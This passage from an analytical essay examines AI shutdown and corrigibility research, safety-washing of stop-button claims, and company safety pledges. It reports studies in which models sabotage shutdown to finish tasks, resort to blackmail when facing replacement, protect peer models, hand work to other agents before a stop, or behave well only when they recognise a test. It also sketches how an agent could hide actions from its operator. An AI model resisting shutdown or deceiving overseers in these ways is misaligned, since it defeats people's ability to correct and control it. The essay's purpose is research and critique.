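About half of the safety benchmarks had a strong positive correlation with capability. A developer could raise its score on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On benchmarks with a strong negative correlation, more capable models did worse because they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear or contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

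These figures describe chat models available by mid-2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Some of the correlations may have shifted since, and Ren and colleagues advise developers to reassess the benchmarks regularly as training methods change. They also warn that a low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, not that the benchmark is good.

None of the benchmarks tested whether a model stops when told to, but the method would work for that too. For example, five models might be ranked from most to least capable. On a test of ordinary stop orders, they finish in the same order except that the last two are swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. On a harder test, where stopping means abandoning a nearly finished task, the most capable model comes last and the others, in order of capability, come third, fourth, first and second. Σ*d*²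 is then 36 and the correlation is −80%. A developer that published only the first result could present each new model as easier to stop, even if each did worse than the last on the harder test.

A real study would need more than the seven models Biyani and colleagues tested in their shutdown experiments. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 79% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

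### Overselling a stop function

A vendor might test a stop button by giving an agent a shopping list and pressing the button ten seconds later. The agent has no reason or means to carry on. After a thousand successes, the vendor advertises "proven control over AI agents". The result is useful to the food wholesaler, whose purchasing agent will probably not resist either. But the test doesn't show whether the button would stop an agent that has passed half its work to a second agent, or one that treats the stop order as an obstacle to finishing its task. OpenAI's controls on internet access would presumably also have looked sound in a test where no agent tried to get past them.

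Reliability framing can make the wholesaler's director less likely to notice the gap. If a consultant has told him that an off switch for an agent is like the emergency stop on a saw, he may accept a test that counts worn switches and broken relays, as a test for a saw would. A legal minimum can have a similar effect, which Adam Thierer warned about as a "false baseline" of safety.

Developers can also count better instruction-following as shutdown research. An order to stop is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better will probably stop more often too. In Ren and colleagues' results, scores on the benchmarks closest to instruction-following rose with capability, which suggests that each larger model would bring some improvement in stopping anyway. That improvement still helps the clerk trying to stop the purchasing agent, but a funder who supported it as shutdown research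 may have paid for something the developer would have produced without the grant.

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of Biyani and colleagues' fake orders to stop, which would have raised its score on a test that counted only how often a model stops.

One remedy is to compare versions of the same model with and without the new shutdown training. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such conventions, because those under pressure to report progress tend to ignore them. They prefer measures designed to remove the effect of capability. Their example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. A measure that leaves out the accuracy component had a correlation of 20.1%.

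A shutdown benchmark could do something similar by giving each model the same stop order early in a task and again just before the end. If a model stops 99% of the time early on and 90% of the time near the end, the nine-point gap is unlikely to be due to misunderstanding the order. A larger model that simply understood orders better would stop more often at both points, without necessarily narrowing the gap.

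Ren and colleagues trace safety-washing to three causes: people treat anything from a safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety to please grantmakers. Reliability framing probably makes the third easier, because every product team wants its agent to be more reliable and almost any product improvement can pass as reliability research. A funder looking specifically for work on agents that resist shutdown could reject a proposal about faster order processing as off topic.

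### Promises to stop building

A company can also promise to stop and later withdraw the promise. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company would set the level at which a model's severe risks became intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

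The headline of Sloan (2024) in *Fortune* called this an "AI 'kill switch' to prevent Terminator-style risks". But the promise was about whether to build or release a model. It did not require anyone to be able to stop a model that customers were already using, so it would not have helped the wholesaler's clerk. Sloan was more cautious in the article itself, pointing out that the agreement had no legal force, set no specific thresholds and did not bind companies that did not join.

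The commitments also allowed companies to change their approach if they published their reasons. A company that weakened its rule for stopping could therefore argue that it was still keeping the agreement.

Anthropic had made a firmer promise of its own in 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before reaching that level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a roadmap of safety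 goals, risk reports and a procedure for external review.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change from inside the company, points out that earlier versions allowed revision and specifically warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

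The withdrawal alone does not show that the original pledge was safety-washing, since a company can make a promise sincerely and later change its mind in public. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a pledge that sounded firmer than it was. An honest description would have mentioned the exit clause as prominently as the promise.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without a pledge requiring it to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes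 a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A customer who relied on either headline might misunderstand what Anthropic had stopped.

Amodei also called for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The proposal resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped, except that it would also bind competitors. This is consistent with the company's stated reason for dropping the pledge. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes.

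The promises made in Seoul and by Anthropic can't be blamed on reliability framing, because both were justified by severe or catastrophic risks. Such promises are also hard to check, since nobody learns whether a company will keep one until a model crosses the threshold. A promise by the wholesaler to rehearse a shutdown every three months would commit it to much less, but would be harder to fake, because anyone with access to its records could find out within three months whether the rehearsal took place.

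### Whether small failures are useful warnings

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) raise an objection that would apply even to a shutdown method that worked as intended. They examine how humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. One possibility is a ban on research into more capable systems, and they think an accident is one of the most plausible routes to such a ban. If so, safety work that prevents accidents may also prevent the ban.

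They illustrate this with a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is hurt, and research continues. By 2040 developers have built a far more powerful system that gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research in time.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if powerful systems stay safe, developers will keep making them more powerful. Mark Beall treats a similar effect as an advantage. He argues for the AI Kill Switch Act on the grounds that off switches speed up product releases.

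They say that the value of a lost warning is hard to estimate and has to be weighed against the harm the accident would do, and they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. The value depends heavily on the kind of accident, as some invented figures show. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by ten percentage points, making the ban worth $100 billion. If the missing money in the wholesaler's payroll account raised the chance of a ban by one in a billion, the incident would be worth $100 as a warning, far less than the wages. A widely reported break-in that raised the chance by one in 10,000 would be worth $10 million. The objection is therefore weak against preventing everyday failures and stronger against preventing dramatic ones. Someone who considers human extinction much worse than a trillion-dollar loss would put all these values higher.

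In their published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred accept that preventing accidents could backfire but doubt that relying on accidents is a good alternative. They question whether anyone may make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed. They also expect companies to dismiss a small accident as a fixable technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning, because they could behave well until they were powerful enough to stop pretending. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they used it to argue for a ban.

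Sterri and Skjelbred would rather draw support for a ban from anger about jobs lost to automation, even if that means letting automation proceed quickly. They admit that this is ethically dubious too.

Cappelen and colleagues answered that they support using accidents that happen, not causing or allowing them. They want people to work harder at turning an accident into effective policy. This rules out the most troubling reading of their proposal, but they accept that the approach may still make accidents more likely, since effort that goes into preparing a political response is not available for prevention.

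Shutdown research is less exposed to the objection than most safety work. Better training may prevent a failure so completely that nobody learns it was possible, but an operator uses an off switch only after something has gone wrong, which leaves an event to report. Cappelen and colleagues themselves think a near-accident might be enough to produce a ban. The warning is lost if a company stops its agent and tells nobody, but if companies had to publish every emergency stop, the public could get the warning without the accident.

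Advocates who spend years describing failed shutdowns as ordinary reliability defects give companies the language to explain an accident away. When an agent ignores a stop order and does serious damage, its developer can say that all software has bugs and that it has fixed this one. That may be true, but if the failure was an early sign that capable agents resist shutdown, the advocates will have made that sign easier to miss.

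### Changing the test instead of the reason

Advocates of reliability framing can reply that dropping it would not prevent exaggerated claims, because talk of catastrophe sells products too. In Scholl's example, the company presented its software as the safest route to general intelligence, not as a more dependable office tool. The headline about Terminator-style risks credited 16 companies with a kill switch that none of them had promised to build.

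A commenter on *Beware safety washing* observes that safety-washing is harder to expose than greenwashing, because an outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Ordinary shutdown is a partial exception, because an outsider can check whether the purchasing agent stopped, how long it took and which payments went out afterwards. If an advocate promises only ordinary shutdown, customers can verify the promise.

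A demanding test can accompany an argument from reliability or one from catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. The aim was plainly to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal specified an opponent, a standard of comparison and a deadline, which made it much more informative than a promise to take weapons seriously, but Anthropic judged its own success. A vendor of off switches could set up the same kind of contest without mentioning weapons or extinction.

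This defence works only if someone insists on the demanding test. The wholesaler's director has a good reason to pay outsiders to attack his off switch, because a thief who can block it could empty the payroll account. But better testing corrects false claims only about threats that buyers already worry about, and they may not worry about an agent that resists shutdown.

### What an honest shutdown claim must state

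A commenter on Scholl's post recommended a questionnaire that asks researchers who claim their work reduces extinction risk to explain how. People can learn to fill in such forms without changing their work, so a form for shutdown claims should ask for facts that a customer can check. At a minimum, it should ask which system the vendor tested, under what conditions, who tried to defeat the off switch, and what the vendor did not test.

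Suppose a vendor offers the wholesaler a product called HaltNow, with the slogan "Stops any AI agent in two seconds. 100% success in 500 tests." The vendor's internal records contain details that are missing from the slogan.

| What the claim must state | What the slogan says | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Any AI agent" | One purchasing agent, using one model and working alone |
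| Conditions | "500 tests" | A genuine stop order in the first minute of a task, with no real payments |
| Who tried to defeat it | Nothing | Nobody, and the agent had no reason to carry on |
| What the vendor did not test | Nothing | Delegated work, scheduled payments, forged orders, and later versions of the model |

The slogan also leaves it unclear what "stops" means. HaltNow ended the agent's program within two seconds, but the vendor did not check whether the agent had already scheduled a payment for midnight. To make an honest claim, the vendor has to say whether the product halts computation, cuts access, cancels pending work or brings everything to a safe state. The vendor should also report the slowest stop, not just the average, because one slow stop could cost the wholesaler more than hundreds of fast ones save.

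Even the 500 successes are weaker evidence than "100%" suggests. If a product has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 0.6% for 500 trials. If HaltNow's customers make 2,000 stops a month under the same conditions as the tests, that rate would mean about 12 failures a month. The calculation does not apply to stops made under other conditions.

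The vendor could honestly write: "In all 500 tests, HaltNow ended one purchasing agent's program within two seconds of a genuine stop order. The agent was working alone and had no reason to resist. Nobody tried to defeat the product. We did not test forged orders, delegated work, scheduled payments or other models." The wholesaler's director would then know that if his agent delegates work, he needs another test before he relies on the product.

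He might ask the vendor to hire an outside team to run 50 more tests. This time the team tells the agent that finishing the order matters more than anything else and lets it start other programs. In six of the tests, or 12%, the agent hands the work to a second agent before HaltNow takes effect, and the ordering continues. The vendor could pool all 550 tests and advertise 98.9% success, but that figure would describe neither the easy tests nor the hard ones. The vendor should report the two results separately and say who the testers were, how long they had and whether the vendor could stop them from publishing.

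A customer who compares HaltNow's four careful sentences with a rival's promise to stop any agent may well choose the rival, even if the rival has done no tests. The vendor therefore has little incentive to be the first to admit what it left out. Large customers and the experts who write standards for the EU's stop-button rule could change this by asking every vendor for the same four facts. Both should also require new tests when the model changes, because HaltNow's 500 successes were with a model that its developer may replace next month.

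## The shutdown problems that a reliability argument can leave out

Suppose the wholesaler's director doubts that one off switch is enough and buys another from a different vendor. Each switch has faults of its own that make it fail once in 1,000 uses. If those faults are independent, both switches fail together once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000). But if both rely on the same network connection, and that connection is down once in 100 uses, they fail together about once in 100 uses, so the second switch barely improves reliability.

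When one broken connection disables two shutdown switches, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They know how to look for such failures, and might put one of the switches on a separate network. Critics of the reliability argument worry about a different common cause, the agent itself. An agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to seek out and defeat every switch that stands in its way, whereas a broken connection disables switches only by accident. How often the switches fail then depends on the agent's goals and abilities as well as on the quality of the parts.

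### The incentive to prevent a shutdown

Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 units of whatever it is pursuing if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down, and the chance of shutdown is 30%. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 1 unit, its gain is 10 − 1 = 9, which is 2 more. In general, the agent gains by preventing shutdown whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of continuing exceeds what it must give up. If the chance of shutdown were only 5%, the same agent would leave the switch alone, because it would be giving up 1 unit to save an expected 0.5.

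This holds even if the agent does not fear death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent to fetch coffee, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Words like "expects" and "wants" mean only that the agent acts as though it had expectations and goals.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) compares two systems to explain when the incentive matters. MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, doesn't represent the possibility of people shutting it down and can't prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent does represent its off switch and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down also depends on the agent's preferences. Emergency-stop standards were written for machines even simpler than MuZero.

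The reliability argument can cover intelligent opponents as well as worn parts, since security engineers routinely plan for both. They would advise the wholesaler to give its agent tight permissions, which make it harder, perhaps impossible, for the agent to prevent a shutdown. But the wholesaler can't deny the purchasing agent all access to its bank account, as it would a thief, because the agent needs some access to be useful. Permissions can also fail, as OpenAI's controls did before the Hugging Face break-in. Corrigibility researchers want an agent that has no reason to test its permissions.

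### What Soares and colleagues asked for

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a corrigible agent would have to do. It would tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It would preserve people's ability to correct it as it changed itself or created other agents. Testing whether an agent stops when someone presses a stop button covers only a small part of these requirements.

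Soares and colleagues thought that penalising an agent for deception would not be enough, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for ways the penalty does not cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, which would be a strange repair. They wanted a design in which the agent never has an incentive to deceive its programmers.

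They then studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

One idea is to compensate the agent for being stopped. The table continues the earlier example, with a 30% chance of shutdown. It assumes that interfering with the button always works and lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

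| Compensation for being stopped | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of preventing the press | Value of causing the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 |

The agent prevents the button press if the compensation is too low and causes it if the compensation is too high. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm to make people press it. Only compensation close to 10 leaves people in control of the button, and the right figure changes as the agent works. If the purchasing agent finds a deal that raises the value of continuing from 10 to 50, compensation of 10 no longer removes its incentive to prevent the press.

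Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to such an event. He imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or of the person, but it would have no reason to if it did not care whether they went off. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea so that the compensation adjusts itself. If *N* is the value of the agent's normal goal and *S* the value it places on shutting down properly, an agent that someone stops receives *S* plus a correction:

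correction = (expected *N* if nobody presses the button) − (expected *S* if somebody does)

This makes pressing the shutdown button and not pressing it equally good for the agent in expectation, whatever the agent does first. The agent shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice anything to change the chance that the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this approach.

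The agent does not pass its obedience on to the systems it builds. Because the compensation always makes up for what it loses, it behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. If it writes a program to run the wholesaler's delivery vans, and making the vans respond to a stop order costs a cent, it will not spend the cent, however badly an unstoppable van might behave during a shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and may accept bad bets.

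The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of not being stopped is 10. The correction guarantees the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but a more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

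Soares and colleagues concluded that no known solution met all five requirements. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping its machinery immediately could endanger people nearby. The wholesaler faces a small version of this problem when it has to bring its agent's delegated work to a safe state.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and propose giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off, so the goal would work as a tripwire. The agent might also manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this objection less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

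### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want people to keep control of its off switch. In the model, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order from a new supplier. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the order is worth 10 to the wholesaler and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Ordering without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks a clerk who always knows whether the order is good, the order goes ahead only if it is good, so asking is worth 6 on average. The agent gains 4 by leaving the clerk in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that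 an agent never does worse by asking a rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result depends on the shutdown being evidence about the robot's plan. When a person who understands the plan presses the switch, the robot has evidence that the plan was bad. But a lightning strike would be no evidence either way, so the robot would have good reason to install a lightning rod.

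Whether the agent should ask also depends on how often the clerk makes mistakes. If the clerk wrongly approves or rejects orders with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the agent should ask only if *e* is below 40%. If the agent is instead 95% sure that the order is good, ordering without asking is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should ask only if *e* is below 5%. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the clerk must be for asking to be worthwhile. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is confidently wrong may also decide not to ask a competent clerk.

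Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled people with limited rationality who have to communicate their preferences, sometimes at a cost. In their model, an AI system still leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

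The most demanding assumption remains, which is that the robot already aims at what is good for the person. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection the year before. They imagined an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the agent treats the order to stop as evidence about its real goal.

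### Thornley's problem, solution and critics

Thornley's version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is difficult. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

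Making an agent more patient can give it a reason to prevent shutdown. In the first example, preventing the shutdown saved 3 units before costs. Suppose the agent has to give up 1 unit today to save those 3 units in ten days. If it values each day at 80% of the day before, the saving is worth only about 0.3 units to it now, so it leaves the button alone. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, the saving is worth about 2.7 units, so it interferes. The wholesaler still wants a patient agent, because the agent has to buy stock in October for Christmas.

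Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes and criticises this idea. Such an agent prefers a well-stocked warehouse to an empty one at the end of either a two-day run or a five-day run, but has no preference between a two-day run and a five-day run. Because it judges each length separately, it has no reason to give up 1 to prevent a shutdown. Doing so would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a long run, and −1 instead of 0 in a short one.

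This lack of preference is more robust than the indifference that Soares and colleagues studied. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two outcomes, any small improvement to one makes the agent choose it. But an agent that never compares runs of different lengths should not start to favor a longer run when that run's reward increases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this kind of incomplete preference with the uncertainty in the off-switch game.

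Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents in this way. According to Thorstad, the agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the run longer. The researchers gave each agent two scores. One, called neutrality, measures how evenly it chooses between run lengths:

neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The other score, usefulness, compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

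Thorstad objects that people usually want an agent to use extra time when it is valuable. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects ten, while a perfectly neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 5.5. Both get the maximum score for usefulness. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure what people ordinarily mean by useful. The size of the loss outside a grid is unclear, but a food wholesaler has no obvious reason to accept it.

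Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show as much as they seem to, because they leave out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. A dog prefers to eat what it finds on the pavement but may still drop it when told. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone orders it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It may conclude from the order that carrying on would be harmful, or it may simply care about following orders. Thornley argues that training an agent to care reliably about following orders could be hard. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes disobeys is still very far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

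The disagreement depends partly on how much weight real agents give to an order to stop, which researchers can test.

### Whether current models resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In the fullest version of the experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

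The researchers had not yet told these models to accept shutdown. When they did, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with a clearer instruction, and to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Perez notes that, oddly, most models in the same study became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

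Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led in this work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
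|---|---|
| Solve the maths problems | 7% |
| The same, with an instruction to allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |

In the 93% of runs where Gemini did not comply, it often only tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which the strict measure counted as non-compliance along with sabotage. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. All three models always obeyed when the order to stop came after they had finished the maths.

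Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear to them which mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. It raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs where Gemini had been warned in advance. They describe the danger as "accident risk", meaning that unclear instructions could cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They do not claim to have ruled out a weak preference for self-preservation, and even 1,000 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

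A commenter on the post drew a different lesson, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems is behaving as the theory predicts. The theory is that an agent with almost any goal will find shutdown inconvenient, not that models have an instinct for survival. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning today, but writing a special instruction for every unwanted behaviour may not work for long. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model receives in its instructions is much less worrying than one it carries from task to task, because people can add limits to their instructions. If models reliably obey those limits, much of the danger goes away.

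Another commenter mentioned an Anthropic experiment in which models worked for a fictional company and learned that a newer system would replace them. Most resorted to blackmail even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning, or suspicion of the scenario.

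Two 2026 studies used more ordinary tasks. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, the signature check made a large difference to some models. On the harder set of coding tasks, Qwen disobeyed 47.5% of orders without the check and 11.7% with it. But in replays of real developers' sessions, about 61% of disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed the order was genuine.

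On the harder coding tasks, 39% of disobedient responses called the order suspicious and 22% gave priority to the task. On the easier ones, about half gave no reason for disobeying. Kimi K3 treated a stop order about a spending limit as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the easier tasks, disobedience rose from 0.3% when the order came near the start of the task to 1.2% when it came near the end, which fits the idea that models tend to finish work that is nearly done. But on the harder tasks, disobedience peaked when the order came in the middle and then fell.

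*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would break rules to complete office and computing tasks. Two of the seven tasks gave the agent a chance to interfere with shutdown controls, and others involved actions such as spending another team's budget. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

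The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Stressing how much the task mattered had little effect. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the approved method, so that only the shortcut would work. The 5.1% covers all seven tasks, and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight conditions, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance. Still, the pattern fits the incentives, because the agents broke the rules mostly when obeying them meant failing the task.

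Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* adds reports of models that protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. If this happens outside experiments, it is the kind of common-cause failure that the wholesaler's director overlooked. A company might use one model to watch another and treat them as independent safeguards, when both could fail for the same reason.

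Together, these experiments show that current models sometimes put a task ahead of an order to stop, and that clear instructions and verified orders prevent most of this behavior. They provide little evidence of a general drive to survive.

### How much of this the reliability argument now covers

An advocate can reply to the critics that resisting shutdown is a reliability failure. If the purchasing agent ignores a genuine stop order to finish restocking, the wholesaler loses money whether the cause is a bad instruction or a dangerous goal. This reply would have been weak in 2015, when corrigibility was a problem for agents that did not exist, but the advocate can now point to products that companies already use.

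The reliability argument needs only the premise that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones will too. Even some people who doubt the catastrophe argument accept this. Thorstad disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe, but he does not expect opponents of that claim to deny either point about current or future systems.

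Ordinary losses can also justify research that goes beyond patching individual faults. Suppose a developer sells agents for 200 kinds of work, and writing and testing a clear shutdown instruction costs $2,000 for each, or $400,000 in total. The developer may have to spend that again for the next model. A training method that made agents stop reliably in every kind of work would be worth funding at $300,000, even to a developer who thought extinction was impossible. Some research on the incentives themselves, including Thornley's, might be worth funding for the same reason if the loss of performance were small enough.

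The reliability argument therefore covers more of the hard problem than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because it includes resistance to shutdown that people can observe and measure, and whose cost they can estimate.

### Compliance that lasts only as long as the test

A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The judges' average scores were 0.95 or higher for both sets of coding tasks, but 0.79 for the replays of real sessions, close to the 0.81 for genuine use. So researchers can make shutdown tests much harder to recognise. But the models under test may have noticed things that the judges missed.

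An advocate can partly answer this too. A car that runs cleanly in the laboratory but not on the road has an ordinary defect, and regulators can look for it with surprise tests and records from real use. The wholesaler could likewise record every genuine stop order and how its agent responded.

Records from ordinary use are much less helpful if the agent resists shutdown only when an unusual opportunity arises. Suppose resistance is worthwhile to the agent in one task out of 100,000. If the wholesaler ran stop tests on 500 random tasks, there would be a 99.5% chance that none was such a case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the worst version of this a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Researchers can build tests around rare opportunities, but they first need a theory of which opportunities matter, and the agent must not recognise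 the test.

A stop test also cannot detect an agent that keeps its operator from giving the order. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. For example, the purchasing agent might leave the payroll transfer out of its daily report so that the clerk never sees a reason to object. An auditor could catch this today by comparing the report with the bank's records, but that would be harder if the agent understood the business much better than the auditor did.

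Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals that a model receives in its instructions. Their tests do not show what a model would do if it had picked up an unwanted goal in training, and the researchers think such a model might resist more.

### Systems that nobody has observed

No record of present failures can settle how systems that are much more capable will behave. Suppose today's purchasing agent would have to use 5 units of resources to prevent a shutdown, and preventing it would save only 3. The agent allows the shutdown and passes every test. A more capable successor has the same goal and instructions but can prevent the shutdown with 1 unit, so it gains 2 by resisting. The tests on the older agent were accurate, but they measured a system that would have lost resources by resisting. A developer who presented them as proof that the successor would allow shutdown would be safety-washing.

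An advocate needs a forecast to argue for research on the successor before it exists. The forecast can be that more capable agents will be harder to stop and that this will lead to large but ordinary losses, without any prediction of mass death. This gives advocates a middle position, though people who reject predictions of catastrophe as speculative may reject this one for the same reason.

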